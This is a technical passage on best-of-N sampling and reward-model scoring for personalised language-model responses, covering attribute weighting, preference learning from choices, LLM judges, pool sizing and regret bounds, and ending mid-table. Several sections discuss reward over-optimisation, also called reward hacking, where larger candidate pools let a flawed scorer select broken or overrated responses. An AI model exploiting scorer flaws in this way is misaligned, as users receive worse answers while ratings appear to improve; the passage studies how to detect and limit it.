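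The scorer can be less reliable for an unusual preference because responses differ less in how well they satisfy a rare combination of attributes. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity each have a standard deviation of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.7, and the reward model's errors on each are independent with a standard deviation of 5. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.6), the true target scores have a standard deviation of 12.9. For a user with weights (0.8, −0.6), the two attributes largely cancel and the standard deviation is only 5.7. The error in the target score has a standard deviation of 5 for both users, so the correlation between estimated and true scores falls from 0.93 for the first user to 0.75 for the second. Best-of-5 sampling raises the true score by 14.0 of a possible 15.0 points for the first user, but only 5.0 of a possible 6.7 for the second.

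Only the second user's weights lie inside DPA's training range, so a preference within that range can still be hard to score, and one outside it can be easy to score. The calculation also assumes that the reward model is equally accurate on all responses. If its training data included few responses that were both very helpful and very short, its errors on such responses are probably larger.

### Reweighting a multi-attribute reward model

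A multi-attribute reward model scores each candidate once, and any number of users can then apply their own weights to those scores. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the generator writes five answers. The table shows invented scores for correctness and complexity, followed by the target scores for three users who all want correct answers but differ in how much they dislike complexity.

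| Candidate | Correctness | Complexity | (0.96, −0.28) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, textbook derivation | 92 | 80 | 65.9 | 25.6 | −8.8 |
| B, full page | 88 | 60 | **67.7** | 34.4 | 4.8 |
| C, plain paragraph | 80 | 35 | 67.0 | **43.0** | 20.0 |
| D, analogy for children | 62 | 15 | 55.3 | 40.6 | **25.2** |
| E, one line | 50 | 10 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 22.0 |

Each user gets a different answer from the same pool.

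The weights reflect the user's intended trade-off only if the attributes use comparable scales. Suppose correctness were scored from 0 to 4, as in HelpSteer's original scale, while complexity ran from 0 to 100. Candidate C's correctness would be 3.2 and E's would be 2.0. For the user with weights (0.8, −0.6), C would then score 2.56 − 21 = −18.44 and E would score 1.6 − 6 = −4.4. E would score highest in the pool despite being the least correct answer, because correctness could add at most 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points.

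Wang and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every attribute to run from 0 to 100 before training the reward model. However, attributes with the same range can still have different spreads. In the table, correctness has a standard deviation of 16.0 and complexity has 26.6. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, correctness contributes a spread of 12.8 points to the target score and complexity contributes 16.0, so complexity has more influence despite its smaller weight. A system can correct for this by dividing each attribute by its standard deviation over a large, fixed set of responses. Using the standard deviation of the five candidates instead would be risky because, if they all had nearly the same correctness, the division would turn tiny differences, which may be pure error, into large ones.

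The generator and the scorer must also define the attributes in the same way. To train and evaluate the DPA generator, Wang and colleagues defined helpfulness as the average of UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Mao and colleagues used the reward model's first output, which is HelpSteer's helpfulness rating. In their experiments with DPA, the generator and the scorer therefore applied the same weight to different measures.

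Reweighting doesn't help the learner who wants no idioms, since none of the ten attributes covers idioms. If "Do your homework on the company" and "Read about the company" receive identical ratings, they tie under any weights. In practice the ratings will differ slightly, but only for reasons other than the idiom.

A weighted sum also can't express a preference for a target amount of an attribute, such as a length of about 150 words. Any nonzero weight on length favours the longest or the shortest candidate when the other ratings are equal. For such a preference, the scorer should measure the distance from the desired amount, as Chang and colleagues did with their steering error.

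### Learning the weights from a few choices

Many users cannot state their weights but can say which of two responses they prefer. A scorer can learn from these choices if it assumes that people's tastes are built from a small number of shared components. User $u$'s reward is then

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,J}\,\phi_J(x,y)$$

This looks like the target score, but the components $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$ come from other people's choices instead of a fixed list of attributes. Researchers call the form *low-rank* because a table of every user's reward difference for every pair of responses, however large, has rank at most $J$.

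Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use this form in a method called PReF:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of responses, with several people judging each pair, and arrange their choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair.
2. Split the table into user weights and component scores with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two thin ones. Use the result as the starting point for training a network that predicts the component scores from the text.
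3. For a new user, keep the components fixed and ask for some comparisons. Fit only the $J$ weights, by logistic regression.

The choice of questions in step 3 affects how many are needed. Suppose there are two components, plain wording and brevity, and the user has preferred a response that was both plainer and shorter. Either component could explain the choice, and more pairs of this kind would not show which one does. The user would need to compare a plainer response with a shorter one. PReF looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far, and about 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

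The components don't necessarily correspond to traits a person would name, because different sets of components can produce the same rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their components, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal".

The main test of PReF used a language model to simulate 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise responses. PReF scored 77% after five answers from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The text describes these figures as a measure of how well the scorer ranks unseen pairs, but the table's caption calls them win rates, so they are hard to compare with other results. An earlier method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which encodes a user's choices as a hidden vector, scored 78%, 80% and 80% after the same numbers of answers.

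Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to learn their weights. They then made 15 more, each between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, especially because the components came entirely from simulated users. However, the study did not test responses adapted to another person's weights, so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

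*LoRe* (2025) uses the same low-rank form, and its developers report better predictions for new users than earlier methods gave. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, reran several of these methods alongside their own, VRF. VRF represents each user as a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights, so it can be less certain about a user who has made few choices. The comparison also includes PAL, which places each user at an ideal point and rewards responses for being close to it. These are the pairwise accuracies for users who were absent from training:

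| Scorer | Simulated users (PersonalLLM) | Real users (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 61.6% |

The simulated users are the most diverse group that Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested, but they must agree about most pairs, because a reward model with no information about the individual user predicts 90.5% of their choices. In the same test, PReF scored 94.4% on users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones.

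With real people, the best personalised scorer was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than one reward model for everybody. At 62% accuracy, the formula above gives a gain of about 0.43 standard deviations from five candidates. The scorers had little to learn from, because PRISM users had only 5.7 conversations each on average, and some of the errors must reflect inconsistent choices. Shenfeld and colleagues report much higher figures on PRISM, with win rates of 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But they added language-model annotations to the dataset because the real participants had not judged the same pairs, and simulated people seem to be far more predictable than real ones.

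An average over all users also gives little information about the unusual ones. A single shared reward model serves typical users well, so personalisation might add nothing for them but help a minority a great deal. Lee, Kweon and colleagues group users by how uncertain VRF is about them, which is different from grouping them by how far their tastes are from the average.

Scoring with shared components will probably also work less well for unusual users. If nobody in the training data cared about idioms, no component will track them, and asking the learner more questions won't help. VRF also requires the weights to be positive and sum to 1, so every user's reward is a weighted average of the components. If all the components reward a friendly tone, VRF cannot represent someone who dislikes it. PReF can represent that person because it allows negative weights, although it pulls all weights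 toward zero when the user has answered few questions.

### Giving a judge the preference in words

A language-model judge can handle preferences that no reward model has components for. The system prompts the judge with a description of the preference, the user's request and the candidates, then asks it to rate each candidate or choose between two. With five candidates, comparing every pair takes ten judgements and a knockout tournament takes four. Judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the system should randomise the order or ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

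Descriptions of the target preference work best when the judge can check a response against them. The prompt "Does this answer contain an idiom? List any you find" gives the judge a definite task, and a person can verify the list. With "Would a shy, practical person like this answer?", the judge has to guess at tastes that the description leaves out.

The available accuracy figures for judges are modest. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared scorers with human ratings of personalised responses. Small reward models trained for the task reached a Spearman rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used as judges, did about as well. If the same correlation held among candidates for a single prompt, a scorer would order about 60% of pairs correctly. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits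 how well any scorer could have done.

Those ratings came from annotators rather than the users whose preferences the responses were meant to fit, and the paper argues that the user should ideally be the judge. The correlation could therefore understate or overstate how well a judge agrees with the user. A developer can measure this agreement by having the user pick the better response in some pairs and comparing those picks with the judge's. Twenty pairs would give an estimate to within about 20 percentage points, which is enough to detect a useless judge but not to compare two decent ones.

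*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested how well scorers predict individual preferences without any information about the user. Its questions, about the arts, lifestyle and society, come from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human annotators rated the responses that followed the list 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria, and the others about 1.5.

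| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL, fine-tuned | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

These accuracies are well above chance, although the scorers had no information about what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like. A scorer could also get many pairs right by choosing the response that is better in general, since annotators rated the chosen responses at 4.9 to 5.0 for general helpfulness and the rejected ones at only 4.3 to 4.6. Gemini's lead is also suspect because it wrote the responses it was judging.

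This shows that a scorer can get 70% of pairs right while ignoring the user completely, though not how accurate a judge would be with a description of the preference. Ignoring the user is least likely to work when the preference is unusual, so any test of a personalised scorer should include a comparison scorer that has no information about the user. Giving the scorer more information can also reduce its accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that this happened when they added a user's raw history to a standard reward model's input, because the model had not been trained on such input.

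*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports much higher figures. It trains a seven-billion-parameter model to reason about examples from a person before judging. The model reaches 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two test sets, CCAT and CMCC. Researchers also use collections with these names to study authorship, so the task is probably closer to recognising someone's writing style than to predicting which answer they would find useful. Larger models and models that reasoned before judging did better in these tests.

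Written instructions and choices can be combined, since each conveys some of what the other misses. PRISM participants wrote their own instructions for how a model should respond to them. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, responses generated with these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices. The comparison used simulated judges, and PReF had the advantage of reward-guided generation, so it doesn't prove that choices carry more information. Still, people may find it hard to describe everything they want. The learner could write "no idioms" and also mark a few answers as good or bad, which the judge could use as examples.

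### Rejecting every candidate

Best-of-N always returns a response, even if the user would dislike every candidate. A reward model trained on comparisons cannot detect this, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. It gives the same preference probability for rewards of 4 and 3 as for rewards of −1 and −2, so no particular reward marks the point at which a response becomes acceptable.

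Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply that point by letting annotators reject all of the responses they see. Economists call such a choice an *outside option*. With $J$ responses, the probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + e^{R(x,y_1)} + \dots + e^{R(x,y_J)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, whose reward is fixed at 0. A response with a positive reward is more likely to be chosen than rejected when it is the only one on offer, so 0 separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The annotator rejects both responses 67% of the time when their rewards are −1 and −2, but only about 1% of the time when they are 4 and 3.

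The extra data takes little effort to collect. Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could already mark both responses as invalid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small simulated task. A 270-million-parameter model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the annotator, accepting positive continuations and rejecting negative ones. They counted *false acceptances*, in which the reward model approved a selected response that the classifier rejected. With ordinary best-of-N and a threshold of 0, false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, because a larger pool gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response.

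They therefore raise the threshold as the pool grows. Let $F(t)$ be the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most $t$. The threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ candidates satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

so the best of $N$ responses to a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single response would be at a threshold of 0. If 90% of responses to hard prompts score below 0, the threshold for 32 candidates is at the 99.7th percentile. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four candidates to 0.75 for 32.

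Drawing up to 32 candidates in two batches with these thresholds reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63 and raised precision, the share of approved responses that were acceptable, from 88.0% to 94.3%. The average quality of the selected responses hardly changed. However, the counts and precision imply that approvals of acceptable responses fell by about a third, from roughly 1,540 to 1,040, so the stricter threshold probably rejected many good responses too. These totals exceed the 1,000 prompts that Rho and Lee say they tested, so the counts and percentages may not describe the same data.

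For an unusual preference, the threshold for accepting a response has to be the user's own. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt but not with the person, so a model trained on other people's rejections would accept an answer full of idioms. The simplest fix is to let the user answer "neither" whenever they compare two responses, and to fit the threshold along with the weights. A judge can do something similar if its prompt lets it answer that no candidate meets the description.

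When the scorer rejects every candidate, the system can draw more, switch to another method such as retrieved examples, or tell the user that it has no suitable answer. Frequent rejections suggest that the model produces suitable responses too rarely for selection to work, which strengthens the case for retraining.

### Filtering before ranking

A weighted sum lets a candidate make up for a low score on one attribute with a high score on another. This is reasonable for helpfulness and brevity, but not for safety or factual accuracy. In the earlier pool, the user with weights (0.6, −0.8) received D, the analogy for children, even though its correctness score was only 62. With these weights, a drop of 10 points in complexity compensates for a drop of 13 in correctness. The user may want very simple answers but probably doesn't want them to be false.

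Increasing the weight on correctness would protect against this at the cost of changing the preference. A better approach is to remove the candidates that fail a requirement, then rank the rest by target score. If $c(x,y)$ measures correctness and $\tau$ is the minimum, the system returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \,:\, c(x,y_i) \ge \tau} v \cdot r(x,y_i)$$

With a minimum of 75, only A, B and C are acceptable. The original weights still determine which acceptable answer is selected, so the user gets C, the plain paragraph.

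Mao and colleagues say that with hard safety thresholds, small changes in a preference vector can have abrupt effects, so their local consistency condition may fail. Their system selects responses by a different standard from the one used to evaluate them. In the evaluation prompt, they instruct the judge to rule against unsafe, misleading or factually wrong responses regardless of verbosity, but the scorer that selects the responses has no such rule and uses only two of the reward model's outputs.

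In one example published by Mao and colleagues, the prompt is "explain master slave replication nsql", where the last word is probably a misspelling of NoSQL, a family of databases. Both the best-of-5 and the RPS responses instead describe replication in NSQ, a messaging system that has no built-in replication. GPT-4o-mini preferred the RPS response, and Mao and colleagues call it more technically accurate. An instruction that wrong answers should lose can't help when both answers are wrong, but an effective accuracy filter would have removed both and triggered the fallback.

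The filter should be separate from the preference scorer, so that one model's blind spot doesn't affect both stages. Wang and colleagues warn that if their reward model fails to detect harmful content, a model trained with it may produce such content. The same failure would allow best-of-N selection to choose a harmful candidate. A filter could check factual answers against retrieved documents and run tests on code.

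Filters make mistakes too. If 10% of candidates contain a serious error and the filter catches 80% of those without removing any good ones, about 2% of the surviving candidates still contain one. The selected response may be more likely than that to contain an error if the user's preference favours answers in which errors are common, such as confident answers without qualifications.

A filter can also remove what an unusual user wants. If a general-purpose reward model scores terse answers low, requiring a minimum score from it as a quality check will discard them before the user's weights have any effect. Each filter should therefore test a specific requirement, such as whether the answer is true or safe, and leave matters of taste to the preference scorer.

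## How many candidates to draw

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a response that suits the user, but it also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. The best number of candidates depends on how often the generator writes suitable responses and how large the scorer's errors are. A developer can estimate how often suitable responses appear with a short pilot, and learn about the scorer's errors by comparing its choices with the user's.

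### A pilot to estimate p

Let $p$ be the probability that a single response satisfies the target preference. To estimate it:

1. Collect 20 prompts of the kind that the user sends.
2. Draw five responses to each, with the system prompt and temperature of the planned system.
3. Have the user mark each response as suitable or unsuitable. The share of suitable responses among the 100 is the estimate of $p$.

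The scorer shouldn't do the marking, because its blind spots would then affect both the estimate and the later selection.

If the draws are independent, the chance that a pool of $N$ contains at least one suitable response is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Suitable responses ($p$) | Chance with 5 draws | Chance with 16 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 14 |
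| 5% | 23% | 56% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 299 |

Five candidates, the usual number in RPS, are plenty for the first of these users and almost useless for the last.

A pilot of 100 responses gives only a rough estimate of $p$. If 20 of them are suitable, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 13% to 29%, so the chance of success with five draws could be from 50% to 82%. The true uncertainty is greater, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If none of the 100 is suitable, $p$ could still be as high as 3%.

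The average can also mislead when $p$ varies a lot between prompts. Suppose $p$ is 40% for half of the prompts and zero for the other half. The average in the pilot would be 20%, and the formula would give a 67% chance of a suitable response with five draws. The real figure is 46%, and no number of draws could raise it above 50%. Checking the results for each prompt can reveal this problem. Five responses are too few to estimate $p$ well for a single prompt, but if several prompts have no suitable response while others have three or four, $p$ probably varies a lot.

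### When to stop sampling

A developer usually knows the largest pool that the budget and the user's patience allow, and can use it to calculate the minimum $p$ needed. For a 90% chance of success, $p$ must be at least 13% with 16 draws or 37% with five. If the pilot estimate is well below the minimum, the developer should change how the system generates candidates before paying for more of them. Stating the preference more clearly costs almost nothing, and adding examples to the prompt may also raise $p$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 10% reduces the draws needed for a 95% chance of success from 299 to 29.

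The developer should repeat the pilot after each change. If $p$ stays low after the developer has tried a clearer prompt, retrieved examples and a round of revision, the remaining option is retraining, provided enough queries share the preference to justify it.

If a reliable filter can recognise a suitable response, the system can also stop early on individual queries by drawing one response at a time and returning the first that passes. With $p$ at 20% and a limit of 14 draws, this takes 4.8 draws on average and succeeds as often as drawing all 14. However, users wait longer on queries that need many draws, and a full pool might have contained a better response than the first to pass.

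All of these figures give the chance that the pool contains a suitable response, which the scorer still has to identify. Suppose a filter passes 90% of suitable responses and 5% of unsuitable ones. When $p$ is 20%, 82% of the responses that pass are suitable. When $p$ is 1%, only 15% are, because unsuitable responses are much more common. In a pool of 299, about three suitable responses and 15 unsuitable ones would pass the filter. Drawing more candidates increases both groups in the same proportion.

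### Why more draws can hurt

Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, every extra candidate raises the expected quality of the selected response if the scorer's ratings correlate positively with the user's taste. The gains get smaller as candidates are added. With a perfect scorer, expected quality rises by 1.54 standard deviations with ten candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Quality can fall only if the scorer's errors are worse among the responses it rates highest.

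Imagine a user who wants brief answers and a scorer that rates brevity. One response in 100 stops in the middle of a sentence because of a fault, and the scorer gives it a perfect 1, though it is worth 0 to the user. The scorer rates every other response correctly, and these ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns a broken response whenever the pool contains one, so the average value to the user is

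$$0.99^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| Candidates | Chance of returning a broken response | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

Quality peaks at about ten candidates, and best-of-100 is worse than taking the first response. The scorer's average rating keeps rising up to 100 candidates, so a developer who looks only at the ratings would think the responses were steadily improving. This is *over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking.

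### The coverage coefficient and the regret bound

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much quality best-of-N can lose in this way. They compare it with a hypothetical better model, $\pi^*$, which one can think of as always giving the user what they want. Their *coverage coefficient* measures how far the generator $\pi$ is from that model:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

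The fraction is how many times as likely a response is under the better model as under the generator, and $C$ is its average over the better model's responses. A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the better model writes only suitable responses, in the same proportions as the generator, each suitable response becomes $1/p$ times as likely. In that case $C$ is $1/p$, or 10 for a preference that 10% of the generator's responses satisfy, so the pilot also estimates $C$.

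The *scorer error* $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the scorer's rating $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$, over ordinary responses from the generator:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right]$$

For the scorer that gives high scores to broken sentences, the error is 1 on one response in 100 and 0 on the rest, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

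The *regret* is the better model's average true reward minus that of the selected response. Huang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $N$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss from the scorer's errors. Best-of-N can make a response up to $N$ times as likely as it was before, so errors on rare responses matter more in a larger pool. In the worst case, this loss grows with the square root of $N$. For the broken sentences, $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at 100 candidates.

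The two terms are equal when

$$N = \left(\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

which is also the pool size that Huang and colleagues recommend, up to a constant. With a coverage coefficient of 10, this is about 71 for a scorer error of 0.05 and about 19 for an error of 0.2. Nobody should draw exactly 71 candidates on this basis, because the formula omits constants. The comparison is still informative. A scorer with four times the error supports a pool about a quarter of the size. A developer who drew 71 candidates with the worse scorer would reduce the first term from 0.85 to 0.23 but raise the second from 0.87 to 1.69.

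Rarer preferences need more draws. If $C$ rises from 10 to 100 and the scorer error stays at 0.05, the recommended pool grows from 71 to about 330. But the scorer may well also be less accurate on an unusual preference, which favors a smaller pool. With $C = 100$ and an error of 0.2, the bound is larger than the full range of the reward at every pool size, so it guarantees nothing.

For preferences that a response either satisfies or doesn't, coverage is the same for every suitable response. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for this case, with a recommended pool of about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For a coefficient of 10 and an error of 0.05, that is 30 draws. The pilot formula gives almost the same number, 29, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one suitable response when $p$ is 10%, because both pool sizes leave about a 5% chance of a miss.

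### A limit on every selection method

A cleverer way of choosing among the candidates can reduce the damage from scorer errors, but only to a point. For any method that relies on samples from the generator, their probabilities and the scorer's ratings, Huang and colleagues show that there are cases with a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

when the coverage coefficient may be 16 or more. For a preference that 1% of responses satisfy, this is 0.125 with a scorer error of 0.05 and 0.5 with an error of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are worst cases, and a real scorer may make its mistakes in harmless places. Still, the expression is a useful guide to where effort should go. Halving the scorer error lowers the limit as much as making suitable responses four times as common, while additional draws do not lower it at all.

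Best-of-N does not generally reach this limit, even with the ideal pool size. Its regret can shrink as slowly as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the limit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. This is because $N$ has to be large enough for the pool to include good responses, but small enough to limit the effect of the scorer's errors.

### Selecting with a cap

Huang and colleagues separate these jobs in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which adds a second setting, $\beta$, to control how strongly the scorer's ratings influence the choice:

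1. Draw $N$ responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0,\ \hat r(x,y) - \lambda)$ over the pool equals $\beta$.
3. Give each response the weight $\max(0,\ \hat r(x,y) - \lambda)/\beta$. Responses that score below the threshold get a weight of zero.
4. Go through a second set of responses in order, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. A response with the highest possible score is certain to be accepted.
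5. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one further draw from the generator.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first set of responses in step 4 and fell back on best-of-N when the method accepted no responses.

Suppose five responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, because the top two exceed it by 0.35 and 0.15, which averages to 0.1 over all five responses. The table shows each response's share of the total weight, which is how often the method would return responses like it over many draws.

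| Score | $\beta = 0.04$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A small $\beta$ gives the same result as best-of-N here, and a large one stays close to the generator's ordinary behaviour.

The weights limit the damage from errors. However many candidates the system draws, no response becomes more than roughly $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was before selection. In the example with the broken sentences, the method with $\beta = 0.02$ returns a broken response just under 10% of the time, and the average value to the user is 0.85 for any large pool. Best-of-N peaks at 0.82 and then declines as the pool grows. With the right $\beta$, the method's regret is within a constant factor of the lower limit for all selection methods. But the right $\beta$ depends on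 the coverage coefficient and the scorer error, so the developer has to estimate them or tune $\beta$ by experiment.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. The table shows the change in Mistral-7B's accuracy with 8,192 candidates, as a percentage of its accuracy with a single response. The reward models are OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, with about eight billion.

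| Scorer | Task | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| OASST | MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| ArmoRM | GSM8K | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| ArmoRM | MATH | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weak scorer, best-of-N with 8,192 candidates did worse than taking a single response, while InferenceTimePessimism did modestly better than a single response. With the strong scorer, best-of-N did better than InferenceTimePessimism. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K question in detail, using responses from another small model, and found that ArmoRM gave its highest rating to a correct answer. Best-of-N will always answer such a question correctly if the pool is large enough, so more caution can't help and may hurt.

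The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-N always drew 8,192 candidates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N performs about as well when the number of candidates is tuned. Using a better scorer made far more difference than the choice of method. Replacing OASST with ArmoRM took best-of-N from a loss of 12% to a gain of 64% on GSM8K.

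All three tasks have right and wrong answers, and the theory already predicts that best-of-N will do well on such tasks. Huang and colleagues ran one small test on open-ended requests, using 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which method did better. They did not test unusual preferences.

The cap also works poorly when the user's preference is unusual. If 1% of responses satisfy the user and $\beta$ is 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism can make those responses only about ten times as likely, so roughly nine answers in ten will still be unsuitable, even with a perfect scorer. Returning suitable responses every time would require lowering $\beta$ to 0.01. But because the method can't distinguish rare responses that the user wants from rare ones that the scorer overrates, it could then also make a badly overrated response 100 times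 as likely.

### Average reward or win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N because it uses different measures. Sriraman and Block replace the average reward with the win rate against an ordinary response from the generator, and the squared scorer error with the *pairwise error*, which is how often the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary responses is better. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen pool size is optimal, and that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their own regularised method.

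These measures suit preferences well because a user can say which of two answers they like better, while a "true reward" of 0.7 has no obvious meaning. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the ratings, so doubling every rating changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen. When there are no ties, the pairwise error is one minus the familiar pairwise accuracy. It was close to 0.4 for the personalised scorers tested on real people, far above the small errors for which these guarantees are useful.

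However, the win rate ignores how much worse a losing response is, so a response that is slightly too long counts as one loss, the same as one that breaks off mid-sentence. Best-of-N also still over-optimises in this setting when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block's variant limits how much more likely a response can become, and its guarantee does not deteriorate as the pool grows.

### Softer selection and a penalty for the unusual

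*Soft best-of-N* is a simpler precaution. It draws $N$ responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\kappa \hat r(x,y)}$. A $\kappa$ of zero gives every candidate the same chance, and a very large $\kappa$ makes the highest-scoring candidate almost certain to be picked. For the five scores above and a $\kappa$ of 5, the chances are 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested this on 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. They made the scorer agree with the true reward except among its top-rated responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best $\kappa$ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates onward. In a second experiment, they trained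 small reward models to imitate a larger one, using comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these scorers, the larger model's rating of the selected response rose and then fell as the pool grew. With others, any selection by score gave worse responses than picking a candidate at random.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that would make the pool size easy to tune, but they state it too generally. They claim that, as $N$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the relationship between ratings and quality. There is a counterexample if the responses in the top 0.1% by rating are good, the next 9.9% are bad, the rest of the upper half is good and the lower half is bad. Best-of-3 then returns a good response 61% of the time, best-of-50 only 5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time, so quality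 rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the rating up to some point and falls after it, which is probably the usual pattern. In any case, few systems will draw 1,000 candidates to reach a second rise.

The tuning method HedgeTune takes a set of responses with both the scorer's ratings and the true ones, and finds the setting at which the true reward stops improving. For an unusual preference, the true ratings have to come from the user or from a judge that the developer has checked against the user. A developer can run a rougher test with less data by drawing 64 candidates for each of 20 prompts and showing the user, in random order, the responses that the scorer would pick from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. If the user likes the picks from 64 no better than the picks from 16, there is no reason to draw more than 16. Twenty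 prompts will reveal only large differences, but these matter most.

The right amount of softening depends on the type of error the scorer makes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots from images and instructions, scoring safety and task completion separately. With 75 candidates, no single degree of softness was best on both measures under every type of scorer error, and the paper calls soft selection a modest mitigation.

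Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it restrains all rare responses alike. They instead lower the ratings of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the generator, so its errors are larger on unusual responses. They then subtract a multiple of this error from each response's rating and pick the response with the highest result.

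The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, and the network was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table gives the accuracy at the best pool size, then with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
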